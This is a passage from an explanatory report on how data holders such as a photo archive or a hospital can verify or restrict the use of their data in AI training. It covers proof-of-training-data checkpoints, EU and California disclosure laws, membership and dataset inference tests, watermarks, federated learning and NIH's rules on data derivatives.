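An attestation gives evidence about the training itself. If the developer trains inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that can prove which code it ran, the hardware can sign a statement linking the program, the hashes of the data and the hash of the resulting weights. This requires suitable processors for the whole run, and anyone relying on the statement has to trust the chip maker and the chip's resistance to tampering. An attestation also covers only one run. If the developer started from a model that another company had already trained on the archive's photographs, an accurate attestation of the later training would not list those photographs.

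Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a method for training on ordinary processors, which they call proof of training data. Before training, the developer hashes every item and combines the hashes into a seed:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the items of data, $\circ$ joins the codes end to end, and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a random number that the developer picks. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the training data. If the developer later claimed to have used a different dataset, even one that differed by a single item, the starting weights and the order would no longer match. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. It then gives the data,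 the code and the checkpoints to a verifier.

The verifier's inexpensive test relies on the fact that a model does unusually well on examples it has just seen. For an item $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, Choi and colleagues measure

$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \overline{L}_{\text{held out}}(W) - L(d, W)$$

which is the average error on data kept out of training minus the error on the item. This number should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the item. If there is no jump across a whole batch, the developer probably didn't train on that batch when it said it did. Running the new tests on 1% of the data costs about 1.3% as much as the original training.

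If a stretch of training looks suspicious, the verifier can repeat it, starting from one checkpoint and comparing the result with the next. The weights never match exactly because processors differ slightly, so the verifier has to allow some tolerance. In the main experiment, on a small language model, checkpoints divided the training into 18 segments, so repeating one would take about 5.6% of the original computation. According to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a verifier would not repeat everything because that would take as much computation as the original training, and developers would probably refuse to reveal their data.

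When Choi and colleagues tried to fool their own tests, they detected spliced training runs, invented intermediate checkpoints, and false claims about which data had been used. Undeclared data was harder to detect, because the verifier can't test items it doesn't know about. Repeating a training segment revealed the addition of 5% of a different kind of text, but only if the verifier chose the right segment. If a developer confined the archive's photographs to one of 18 training segments and the verifier repeated three at random, the chance of picking that segment would be one in six. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses small additions and so cannot yet detect copyright violations.

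That is the archive's main worry, since its pictures are 1% of the training set. The archive could give them to the verifier, who could look for a jump at each checkpoint. Choi and colleagues did not try this, but it would resemble the tests that outsiders run on finished models, except that the verifier would have far more information. The verifier would still need hardware that can reproduce parts of the run and access to the developer's confidential material. The method doesn't suit reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, because nobody can commit to data that doesn't exist yet. It may also need adjusting for image models, which often see the same pictures many times.

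### What the law makes developers disclose

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The template is in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Providers must name large public datasets and, for data scraped from the web, the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or the top 1,000 domains. Providers don't have to list individual works. An owner whose website isn't on the list can ask whether the provider used it, but the Commission only recommends that providers answer.

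The rules are least helpful to holders who license their data privately. The Commission requires little detail about licensed data because the rights holders are already parties to the agreements. That is reasonable if the archive dealt directly with the developer. But if it dealt with a compiler that resold the photographs, the developer may only have to describe the dataset in general terms, unless its use is publicly known. A company that modifies a model enough to become a provider itself has to summarise only the data it added, though it must also name the original model. The archive would therefore have to check the summary for each earlier model in turn.

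Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major provider. In August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty to publish summaries, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

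California's AB 2013 has applied to publicly available generative AI systems since January 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the twelve topics that developers' disclosures must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected them. The law does not require a searchable list of works, and OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into broad categories such as public material and data from partners. The developer xAI argues that the law violates its right to free speech and would expose trade secrets. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge on 18 November but had not ruled by 28 November.

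A holder might recognise its data in these summaries if it runs one of the most heavily scraped websites or publishes a well-known dataset. The archive would probably find nothing, because its customer's vision model probably falls outside both laws. The model detects objects, so it isn't generative and is unlikely to count as general-purpose. California also exempts military systems that a developer offers only to a federal body.

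Another Californian bill, AB 412, would go further by requiring developers of generative AI to identify the copyrighted works they trained on. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that this information often does not exist and that developers can't realistically obtain it. CommonPool supports this objection for scraped data, since nobody can identify the owners of billions of pictures from a list of file addresses. The objection is much weaker for licensed data, because the developer knows who supplied the data and only has to record that.

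The archive can therefore require in its contract what the statutes leave out: a signed manifest with hashes of the original files, a description of how the developer processed and mixed them, a list of every model trained on them, and a promise to name the archive and its condition on each model's page. These would fill in the first four rows of the table, but the fifth would still depend on whether the volunteers and the contractor named the model they started from.

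## Testing a finished model for traces of the data

Data holders can look for evidence that a model was trained on their data even if the developer kept no provenance records or refuses to show them. Training usually reduces a model's error slightly more on its training data than on similar data it has never processed, and a holder who can query the model can look for that difference. A holder can also plant a mark in the data before releasing it and check the model for traces of the mark later.

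### Testing one item at a time

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, studied membership inference, which is testing whether a particular record was in a model's training set by querying the model. They trained a second model to distinguish the first model's predictions on its training records from its predictions on other records. The method worked against models built with commercial services from companies such as Google and Amazon. Shokri and colleagues were worried about privacy, because learning that someone's record is in a hospital dataset reveals something about that person's health. Data holders have since become interested in using the test to catch developers who trained on their data without permission.

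Membership inference works poorly on large language models, which typically process each passage only once, among a huge number of others. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried one of the most powerful versions, training more than 4,000 reference models. This version checks whether the suspect model more closely resembles reference models trained with the item in question or those trained without it. The test's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random training item above a random item from outside the training set, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The AUC never reached 0.7 for models that had gone through their data once, and it was 0.553 for the largest, which had about a billion weights.

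The test works better when a model has seen its training data more than once. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model for one pass over a full dataset, the AUC was 0.620. With two passes over half the data, it was 0.744. This is mildly encouraging for the archive, because image models often go through the same pictures many times. But the archive would need to train its own reference models, and it doesn't have the other 4.95 million pictures to train them on.

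Tests that need no reference models take less compute, and some of them seemed to work well until Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, examined how researchers had evaluated them. One test had an AUC of about 0.7 when it compared Wikipedia text from before a model's training with text written afterwards. The AUC fell to about 0.5 when the training and non-training text came from the same period. It was 0.7 again when old Wikipedia text that the model had never trained on replaced the training text, which showed that the test had been detecting the age of the text.

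### Pooling many items

A test that is barely better than guessing on one item can still be useful when its results are combined across thousands of items. Dataset inference compares a model's average error on items the holder released with its average error on comparable items the holder never released. If the model trained on the released items, its error on them should be slightly lower.

Suppose the archive withheld some of its labelled photographs. It runs $n$ released and $n$ withheld photographs through the suspect model and computes

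$$z = \frac{\bar{L}_{\text{withheld}} - \bar{L}_{\text{released}}}{\sigma \sqrt{2/n}}$$

where the two $\bar{L}$ terms are the average errors and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error from one photograph to the next. The bottom of the fraction is the size of the difference that chance alone would typically produce. If the averages differ by 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.2, then 1,000 photographs in each group give a $z$ of about 2.2. A model that had never trained on the photographs would reach that value a little over 1% of the time. This probability is the p-value. With 5,000 photographs in each group, $z$ is 5 and the p-value is about one in 3.5 million.

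The same difference is almost useless for judging a single photograph. If the errors follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen released photograph would have a lower error than a randomly chosen withheld one only about 53% of the time.

Maini and colleagues proposed a method for language models that combines 52 measures of how familiar the model seems to be with a passage. The method uses part of each group of passages to learn which measures are informative for that kind of text, then compares the groups using the remaining passages. They tested it on the Pythia models, whose training data is public. With 1,000 passages per group, it correctly detected training on all 20 parts of that data. It raised no false alarms when they compared two groups of passages that the model had not trained on.

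Maini and colleagues require that the two groups come from the same distribution, that the withheld group stay private, and that the tester be able to see the model's error. Many commercial services return only an answer, without the probabilities needed to calculate the error, so Maini and colleagues suggest that a trusted arbiter, such as a law enforcement agency, could obtain those probabilities.

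Other researchers have tried to do without the probabilities and use only the model's outputs. The method in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) fails if the developer trained on fewer than half of the holder's items. The method in *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) produced a few false positives, most often on the Gutenberg collection of books, possibly because it treated a familiar style as evidence of training.

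### When the groups differ for another reason

$z$ shows whether the two groups differ, but not why. If the archive had released its clearest photographs and kept the hazy ones, almost any vision model would make fewer mistakes on the released group. A difference of 0.02 caused by haze gives the same $z$ of 5 as the same difference caused by training. Adding more photographs makes this worse, because $z$ grows with the square root of $n$, so the false result looks more certain.

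Such differences are hard to avoid. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025), Zhao, Maini (who also led the 2024 study) and colleagues collected posts by a single blogger, shuffled them and fine-tuned a model on some of them. They applied dataset inference to posts that the model had not trained on. The test wrongly indicated training in all five versions of the experiment, with a p-value of 0.002 or less. Each post had its own subject and vocabulary, and the difference between the groups tended to grow as the researchers took more passages from each post.

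Twenty-five passages from one blog post are not 25 independent pieces of evidence, and neither are 25 photographs from one flight, because they show the same town in the same light. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a dishonest holder could supply an unrepresentative withheld group to accuse an innocent developer.

The archive could avoid most of these problems by randomly choosing 5,000 of its 50,000 photographs to withhold before it licenses any. It would choose them one by one rather than by flight and deposit the list with a notary. The withheld and released photographs would then differ only by chance and in whether the developer received them. Some withheld photographs would closely resemble released ones from the same flight, which would make the test more likely to miss real training but not more likely to produce a false accusation. The archive would have a tenth fewer photographs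 to license. An archive that has already released everything can't use this method.

### Whether these tests can prove training

Researchers have disagreed for several years about whether such results should persuade a judge. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that membership tests often mistake items that closely resemble a training item for the item itself. They imagined an auditor who uses such a test in court and a developer who discredits it by showing how often it makes this mistake. For the archive, these similar items would include another company's photographs of the same street.

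Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, raise a more general objection. A test is convincing only if its false-positive rate is known to be low, meaning it would rarely flag a model that was not trained on the data. Measuring that rate directly would require retraining the model without the data, which an outsider can't do. The usual substitute is to run the test on other data that the model was not trained on. But that data can differ in other ways, since newer articles cover different events and unpublished drafts are usually less polished than the final version.

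Publishing something also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model trained without any of her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because its training data would include reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles about the books. A test comparing the two names would wrongly indicate that the developer had used the books themselves. This objection matters much less for the archive, since hardly anyone writes about an individual aerial photograph.

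Zhao and colleagues try to make dataset inference work for holders who have no comparable withheld data. They train a text generator on part of the holder's data, have it write new endings for other passages, and use these endings as the withheld group. Because artificial text differs from real text, they first measure how well a classifier can distinguish the two using only the words. They then give the classifier the suspect model's scores as well, and count only the improvement as evidence that the model was trained on the holder's data.

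Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested this repair, the original method and a third one called CoDeC on 25 language models. Only 201 of 335 results were correct. The original method worked fairly well when the groups were closely matched, but it flagged all three sizes of the OLMo 2 model as trained on questions from two benchmarks that their developers had not used. In each case, the comparison group was that benchmark's test questions, which may differ in difficulty or style.

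The repair needs a lot of data. With 2,000 documents per group it was right in 12 of 32 cases, and with a generator trained on nearly the whole collection it was right in 23. CoDeC checks whether seeing one item from a dataset helps a model predict another, on the theory that a model already trained on the dataset gains little. In the first set of trials, it indicated every time that the model had been trained on the dataset, so it was right half the time. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical tests can't yet replace open records of what went into a model.

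A developer can also make detection harder by rewording text before training. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, found that this weakens the evidence even though the model learns much the same content. They consider membership tests insufficient on their own for copyright disputes. They point out that the court in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 American case about training on books, relied on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model. An archive that has already sued a developer should probably ask for the developer's records before spending much on statistical tests.

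Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026) report more promising results in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*. They estimate what fraction of a holder's pictures an image generator trained on. In place of the withheld group, they use altered versions of the holder's pictures, made with a different kind of generator. They also pass the originals through part of that second generator, so that both groups carry similar digital traces. With 1,000 pictures, their estimates for one large model were off by about 6 percentage points on average. But they tested only cases in which the model had trained on at least some of the pictures, so the results don't show what the method would estimate for a developer that used none of them. The method also works on image generators, not on models that find buildings and vehicles.

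The newer results mostly support Zhang and colleagues. A holder who has already released all their data can use these tests to decide whether to investigate a developer further, but a test is unlikely to settle a court case.

### Marks chosen at random

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence. One is getting the model to reproduce a long passage of the data, as GEMA did with song lyrics in Munich. The archive's vision model produces only outlines and labels, so it can't be tested this way. The other two require the holder to add something to the data before releasing it.

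A canary is a planted item that carries no useful information, such as a random string hidden in a web page's code. The holder picks it at random from a set of equally likely alternatives, keeps the choice secret, and later ranks all the alternatives by the suspect model's error on them. If the model did not train on the canary, its ranking can't depend on which one the holder picked. The chance that the real canary is among the $k$ lowest errors is therefore

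$$\text{false-positive rate} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of alternatives. The holder doesn't need to know anything about how the developer trained the model. Suppose the archive designed 1,000 faint visual patterns, picked one and added it to every photograph. If the suspect model's error was lower with that pattern than with at least 990 of the others, the false-positive rate would be at most 1%. The archive would first have to check that the pattern survived cropping and resizing, and that a model trained to draw outlines would pick it up at all.

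*Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) plants made-up sequences in documents, much as mapmakers drew nonexistent streets to catch copyists. Developers routinely delete duplicate text, which may remove a trap that repeats word for word. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes varying the wording between copies to avoid this, but acknowledges that traps can make a document harder to read and that a determined developer could still remove them.

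A data watermark spreads the mark across the whole dataset as a hidden statistical pattern. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, randomly choose 250 pairs of common words as a secret key. A language model then makes small edits to the dataset so that the two words in each pair appear together more often. To test a suspect model, the holder asks it for 20,000 pieces of text and counts which word pairs appear together unusually often. The p-value is

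$$p = \Pr[Z \ge X], \qquad Z \sim \text{Hypergeometric}(N, K, d)$$

Here $N$ is the number of possible pairs, $K$ is the number that stand out in the model's text, $d$ is the number in the secret key, and $X$ is the number of secret pairs that stand out. The formula gives the probability of getting at least $X$ red balls when drawing $d$ balls from an urn of $N$ balls, $K$ of them red. If 5% of all pairs stood out, an average of 12 or 13 of the 250 secret pairs would stand out in the text of a model that wasn't trained on the data. The chance of 25 or more standing out would be less than one in a thousand.

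Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang fine-tuned four language models on three marked sets of exam questions. The median p-value was below 0.01 for all twelve combinations of model and question set, and the test detected the mark in 58 of 60 runs at the 5% level. It still worked when marked text made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning data. The test needs only the text a model generates, whereas several earlier watermarks require access to the model's probabilities. The models were fine-tuned with three passes over the data, so the experiments don't show that the mark would survive a single pass during pre-training.

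Random marks overcome the main objection to dataset inference, but they help only if the holder adds them before a developer gets the data. The archive might also hesitate to alter its photographs, and a hospital would have stronger reasons not to edit medical records.

### Marks in a jointly trained model

In *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training*, Huang, Shao and Baluta (2026) consider federated learning, in which data holders keep their data. Each holder uses its own data to compute changes to a shared model, and a central server combines the changes. The holders have agreed to the training, but the server may later use the model in ways they didn't agree to. The paper gives military applications as an example. The researchers want each holder to be able to check whether a suspect model came from the joint training.

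In one set of experiments, 30 data holders had equal amounts of data, and a few of them trained on watermarked text. The way a server combines the holders' changes can erase weaker marks, so the researchers designed a mark that is more likely to survive. In a small version of the language model Qwen, one holder testing for its own mark, which covered 3.3% of the training data, got a p-value of 0.018. When four holders pooled their keys, covering 13.3% of the data, the p-value was 5 × 10⁻¹¹.

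A p-value of 0.018 is suggestive, but it would be weak evidence for a serious accusation. Huang, Shao and Baluta count anything below 0.05 as a detection. If all 30 holders independently tested an innocent model at that threshold, one or two of them would probably get a false alarm. An archive that tests a hundred models to find out who has its photographs faces the same problem. It would need a much lower threshold, and so a stronger mark. The pooled p-value is low enough to meet such a threshold, but pooling would require the holders to trust one another with their keys.

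The mark also has to remain detectable after later users modify the model. At 3.3%, it survived most of the further fine-tuning, pruning (deleting the smallest weights) and distillation that the researchers tried, and at 6.6% it survived all of it. The distillation result is limited evidence, because the student model began as a copy of the marked one. If a company trained a new model from scratch on the marked model's answers, the new model might retain much less of the mark.

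All three models were small, with 410 million to a billion weights. Detection sometimes failed, as it did for the smallest, Pythia, where pooled keys covering 10% of the data gave a p-value of 0.104. The method also requires a holder to replace some of its own data with text generated by a language model. A hospital could hardly do that with the records that made its contribution valuable.

### Proof of training and proof of use

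Suppose the archive has a perfect test for training data and applies it to its customer's vision model. A positive result would not show that the developer did anything wrong, because the archive gave it permission to train. The archive's condition was about military use, and the model's weights are the same whether it is counting traffic or choosing targets, so no test for training data can show which it is being used for.

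A positive result is more useful when the model is held by someone who shouldn't have it. If the archive found its mark in a targeting system sold by a defence contractor, it would know that its photographs had contributed to the product. It would still need a brochure, a procurement notice or a witness to show what the product was for, and a contract or statute that bound the contractor. The tests can also support a claim against a developer that never had permission to use the data, and help check whether a developer has removed data as promised.

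A successful test might help the hospital's patients more. If a membership test reliably picked out individual patients, it would be evidence that the heart model was not anonymous and that the GDPR therefore applied to the insurer's use of it. A test showing only that the hospital's records as a whole were used to train the model would not establish this.

All of these tests require access to the model. The archive could download the volunteers' smaller copy and run any number of photographs through it. It could also send photographs to a developer's online service, but the service might return only outlines, without the probabilities that the more sensitive tests need. Outsiders cannot query a model that a company uses only on its own premises, or one that an army runs on a drone or a classified network. An army is also unlikely to let an archive test its targeting software.

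## Training where the data sits: compute-to-data and federated learning

A data holder that never hands over its data has less need to look for traces of it in other people's models. Under compute-to-data, the developer's training program runs on machines the holder controls, and only approved results leave. Federated learning extends this to several holders, with a server combining their results. Both let a holder decide who can access its data and what training they run. The holder has much less control over how the model is used later, because the result that leaves is usually the model itself.

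### A training job inside the hospital

Suppose the hospital wants a developer to build the heart model but does not want to release its patients' records. It first publishes its terms and a description of the records, such as the number of patients and the measurements in each table. *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (Kassem, Banks and colleagues, 2025) describes several systems that turn such terms into rules a computer can check. In one of them, Apheris, the data holder specifies which named users may run which computations on which datasets, and within what range of settings.

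The developer writes a training program without seeing any records, perhaps testing it on made-up ones, and sends it to the hospital. Someone there has to read it, because a malicious program could hide patients' records in the file of weights. With Fed-BioMed, a system for medical research, the holder must approve each program before it runs and can withdraw a dataset at any time. The approved program runs on the hospital's machines, which log each run. The developer can watch the model's error fall without being able to open the records.

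The finished weights go to an "airlock", a review that every output must pass before it leaves. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which the hospital releases weights that pass, together with a log of the review. If the weights fail, the developer gets the log and has to revise the model.

### What the airlock can detect

Secure research environments have checked outputs this way for years. Their staff review each output independently of the researcher who produced it, and *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) describes the process as well understood for traditional statistics. A reviewer can spot a table that shows only one heart patient over 95 in a small town. A trained model's millions of weights are much harder to review, and *Machine learning models in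 trusted research environments* calls checking trained models "very much a specialist activity".

The strongest evidence that a model is safe to release is a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. The developer adds random noise during training, which limits how much any one patient's record can change the result. The guarantee holds against any attacker, but more noise makes the model less accurate. Without this guarantee, reviewers can run membership inference attacks on the model or, failing that, rely on documents describing how the developer trained it.

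Brännvall and colleagues warn that a failed attack may only mean the attack was weak. In their example, a test wrongly flags one record in a thousand. If a reviewer runs it on 1,000 training records, one flag is likely even if the model reveals nothing. Three or more flags would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so the reviewer could easily overlook two patients whose records the model had memorised. The researchers want regulators to treat such tests like laboratory methods, with a stated detection limit for each.

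The answer also depends on who will receive the model. In draft guidelines from July 2026, the European Data Protection Board says that the same information can be anonymous for one recipient and not for another. If the weights are going to one developer working under strict controls, the reviewer can consider only what that developer could find out. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the reviewer has to consider what anyone could find out.

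This review protects the patients' privacy, not their conditions on use, so a heart model that passes could still end up with the insurer.

### Federated averaging

Suppose three hospitals want to train the heart model together. A server sends all of them the same starting weights. Each hospital trains the model on its own records for a while and sends back its new weights, and the server averages them, giving hospitals with more records more influence:

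$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{(k)}$$

Here $t$ counts rounds, $K$ is the number of hospitals, $n_k$ is the number of records at hospital $k$, $n$ is the total number of records, and $w_{t+1}^{(k)}$ is the set of weights hospital $k$ sends back. Suppose three hospitals have 10,000, 20,000 and 70,000 records, and one weight starts the round at 0.40. If local training moves it to 0.50, 0.45 and 0.42, the new value is 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.42, or 0.434. The server does this for every weight, sends out the averages and starts another round.

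Each hospital's records stay in place, but the numbers it sends can still reveal something about them. In a related method, federated stochastic gradient descent, each hospital sends the gradient from a single batch, and an attacker can sometimes reconstruct records from it. Kassem and colleagues give the example of a hospital that allows federated averaging but forbids federated stochastic gradient descent, because weights are harder to attack after a lot of local training.

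Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026), in *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*, report that 87 of 89 federated learning methods they had reviewed in health care did not authenticate the participating computers. Their platform, FLA³, checks throughout training whether each institution still has approval for the study. If a hospital's ethics approval expires during training, its computer stops contributing. If information needed for the check is missing, the platform refuses access.

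The group installed FLA³ at five institutions in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia. In a separate simulation with blood counts from 25 centres, federated training produced a model about as accurate as one trained on pooled data. The platform therefore enforces a purpose limit automatically with little loss of accuracy, but the limit covers only the use of records for training. Once training ends, the weights can be copied as easily as those of any other model.

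Federated averaging also creates more copies of the model than ordinary training. Every hospital receives the current weights at the start of each round, so by the end all three hospitals and whoever runs the server have a nearly finished heart model. Any of them could sell it to the insurer. A hospital that joins to keep control of its records therefore has to trust its partners with the model.

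### Automatic permits and secure enclaves

Kassem and colleagues, who include staff of Google, Intel and NVIDIA, want a common way for data holders to write and enforce their terms. In their December 2025 blueprint, a program called a policy engine checks whether an applicant has met the holder's conditions and, if so, issues a digital permit for one operation. Another program, the guardian, holds the data and acts only on valid permits. The holder can update its conditions in the policy engine without changing the guardian.

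Their simplest example is a hospital that requires a download fee and signatures from designated people. A researcher collects the signatures, pays the fee, and submits proof of both. The policy engine checks that the proofs are genuine and belong to the same person, and the guardian then sends the data. The researcher then has a copy of the records, and the hospital can rely only on the researcher's promises about how they will be used.

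The hospital can keep more control by requiring a secure enclave. The processor uses a manufacturer-installed key to sign a hash of the program it is running, and the hospital compares this hash with that of the program it approved. In the blueprint's version, the permit names the enclave instead of the researcher, so the guardian will send the records only to that enclave. Kassem and colleagues say the hospital should also require proof that nobody can log in to the enclave remotely.

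An enclave lets a hospital without powerful computers use someone else's, because the machine's owner can't read the records or swap the program. The enclave also proves that only approved code ran. But if that code ends by exporting the weights, the proof does not cover what happens to them afterwards.

In another of the blueprint's examples, a hospital taking part in federated learning allows only certain algorithms and requires at least one other data provider to join. The researcher submits a proposal, and a trusted third party checks that the purpose is acceptable. The hospital can also order simulated privacy attacks on the finished model and forbid its use if it leaks private data.

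Neither hospital sets a condition on what people may do with a model that passes. The blueprint would allow one, because it treats models as assets that can have their own guardians. The hospital could register the heart model and require evidence of a medical purpose before each use, but this would work only if nobody outside had a copy of the weights.

### Two ways to release a model

A data holder that has trained a model inside its own systems can release the weights under a contract, or keep them and let outsiders query the model. Brännvall and colleagues point out that nobody can withdraw weights after sharing them, whereas the provider of a query service decides who may use it and can shut it down. The choice affects the answers to all four questions about enforcement.

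| Question | The weights leave under contract | The weights stay inside |
|---|---|---|
| Does the restriction bind the user? | Only if the user signed | Yes, as a condition of access |
| Can anyone show that the data went into the model? | Yes for the original, from the training log, but less easily for altered copies | Yes, from the training log |
| Can anyone see the forbidden use? | Rarely | The holder sees the queries, but may not know their purpose |
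| Is there a remedy that stops it? | A court order against someone who signed | The holder closes the account |

One medical model on Hugging Face shows how a contract for weights can work. To download it, users must accept the licence for the health data, prove that they have completed research ethics training, and agree not to use the model for experiments that harm people. This is more than most open-weight developers ask, but users still end up with the file on their own computers.

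The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has a working example of the other approach. Researchers often measure only some points in a person's genome and estimate the rest by comparison with fully sequenced genomes. Those reference genomes are confidential, so researchers upload their own data to a secure server, which makes the comparison and returns encrypted results. The server deletes the uploaded data after seven days, according to a draft policy (NIH, 2025). NIH does not currently let researchers build such servers from its controlled data, but it is considering whether to allow this for servers that a federal agency funds or runs.

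If the archive kept the weights on its own servers, the model would be almost impossible to use in drones. A drone that has to work without a connection can't send pictures to those servers, and an army would not want the archive to see them anyway. The hospital would find it harder to keep insurers out, because an insurer that submitted twenty measurements for each applicant might look just like a clinic. The hospital would have to check who its customers were and what they did.

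Customers also keep the answers they have already received. With enough answers, an insurer could distil the hospital's model. The hospital could forbid this and limit the number of queries, but a limit low enough to prevent distillation might also be too low for a large clinic's needs.

Hosting is expensive too. The hospital would have to pay for computers, security and support for as long as any clinic relied on the model. It could hire a company to run the service, but that company would then have the weights.

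### Terms that already cover models

Some data holders have extended their terms to models trained on their data, and NIH has gone furthest. It lets approved researchers use confidential genomic data for a particular project, one year at a time, under a contract called the Data Use Certification. The researchers and their institutions may not sell the data or anything NIH classes as a "data derivative", and may not share either with anyone outside the approved request without written permission. When the project ends, they must destroy both, except for the minimum they need to keep as a scientific record.

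On 28 March 2025, NIH announced that generative AI models and their parameters count as data derivatives. Under its notice, *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), researchers may still train such models if NIH approves the use. They may share a model only with collaborators NIH has also approved, and may not keep it after the project closes, though they can apply to renew the project. NIH describes these rules as interim, and they were still on its website in August 2026.

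These rules largely solve the problem that a contract binds only those who signed it. Everyone who may lawfully have the model has accepted NIH's terms, so an insurer can't lawfully buy a copy. The rules also make it hard for researchers who aren't allowed to have the model to check results that depend on it.

The rules name only generative models, so a developer could argue that they do not cover a model that returns a risk score. They are also meant to prevent leaks. In its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), NIH calls the ban on sharing a temporary pause and explains that models may memorise and reveal their training data. If researchers found a reliable way to prevent this, NIH would have little reason to keep the ban, and the control over later use that came with it would probably end too.

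PhysioNet, which distributes a widely used collection of hospital records called MIMIC, has a softer rule. Its *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) tell researchers to treat any model derived from the records as containing sensitive information. Anyone who wants to share such a model should do so on PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the original data. That agreement allows use only for scientific research, and its duties continue after it ends, so in principle the restriction applies to each new user of the model.

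These terms are weak because the guidelines use "should" and the licence limits what researchers may do with "the data" without mentioning models. A company accused of selling a model trained on MIMIC could reply that weights are not data, as developers have argued about other dataset licences. PhysioNet could avoid the dispute by adding a definition, as NIH did.

Astronomers have also faced this question. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile reserves its processed images for scientists with data rights for two years. During that time, according to Rubin Observatory, those scientists may share "derived data products" with others if nobody can use them to recreate the reserved data. In *Data Rights implication for AI Models*, a thread on the observatory's forum, someone asked whether this rule allowed them to release a model trained on reserved images to generate similar ones.

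The reply was that they could, assuming the model could not regenerate an original image exactly, but should label its pictures as artificial. It also said the observatory would probably review this part of the policy as more of its images went into training sets. For now, a model may be exported even if it has learned most of what makes the images valuable, as long as it can't reproduce them. The archive's vision model, which returns only outlines and labels, would easily meet this condition.

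### How NIH enforces its terms

NIH's rules depend on researchers keeping their promises after they download the data. By July 2018, the agency had approved 42,292 requests for data and identified 38 violations, according to NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*. That is about 0.1%, but it counts only violations NIH learned about. *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by GAO, the US government's audit office, found that NIH learned of violations from researchers' progress reports and admissions and from whistleblowers, and did not proactively audit whether researchers followed specific security rules.

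The system can work well when everyone cooperates. In one case, 49 approved users had downloaded a dataset that included data from a person who had withdrawn from the study. NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) records that the agency asked them to destroy the data and all analyses based on it, and confirmed that they did. NIH could do this because it had a list of everyone with access, but the archive has no such list for a model that anyone can download.

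A more recent case involved a professor who broke the rules. McIntire (2026), in *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’*, reports that he obtained children's brain scans and genetic data to study sex differences, then used them with others to write about race and intelligence. The professor denies misleading NIH. The agency suspended his access for three years, its most severe penalty up to then. He told his university that he had destroyed the data, but could not say whether a collaborator had copied it from his home computer. *Good open science improves the lives of America’s youth*, by the organisers of one of the studies (ABCD Study), disputes part of McIntire's account but confirms that the professor shared the study's data with an unauthorised person.

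All these cases concern data, and NIH does not appear to have announced any action over a trained model. A model would be harder to police, because it can be a much smaller file than the genomes it was trained on and its owner can alter it. Since February 2026, NIH has required its repositories to log and audit access and to verify researchers' identities. NIH can use those records to see who downloaded a dataset, but not whether a researcher kept a model after the project closed.

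### Who governs a jointly trained model

The hospital in Kassem and colleagues' blueprint at least writes its own rules for training. Perry and colleagues found that the control artists and musicians have achieved tends to stop at about the same point. These creators have found ways to govern where their files are stored and on what terms they circulate, and in several cases they could also consent to training, but they have rarely had a say in what happens to the model afterward.

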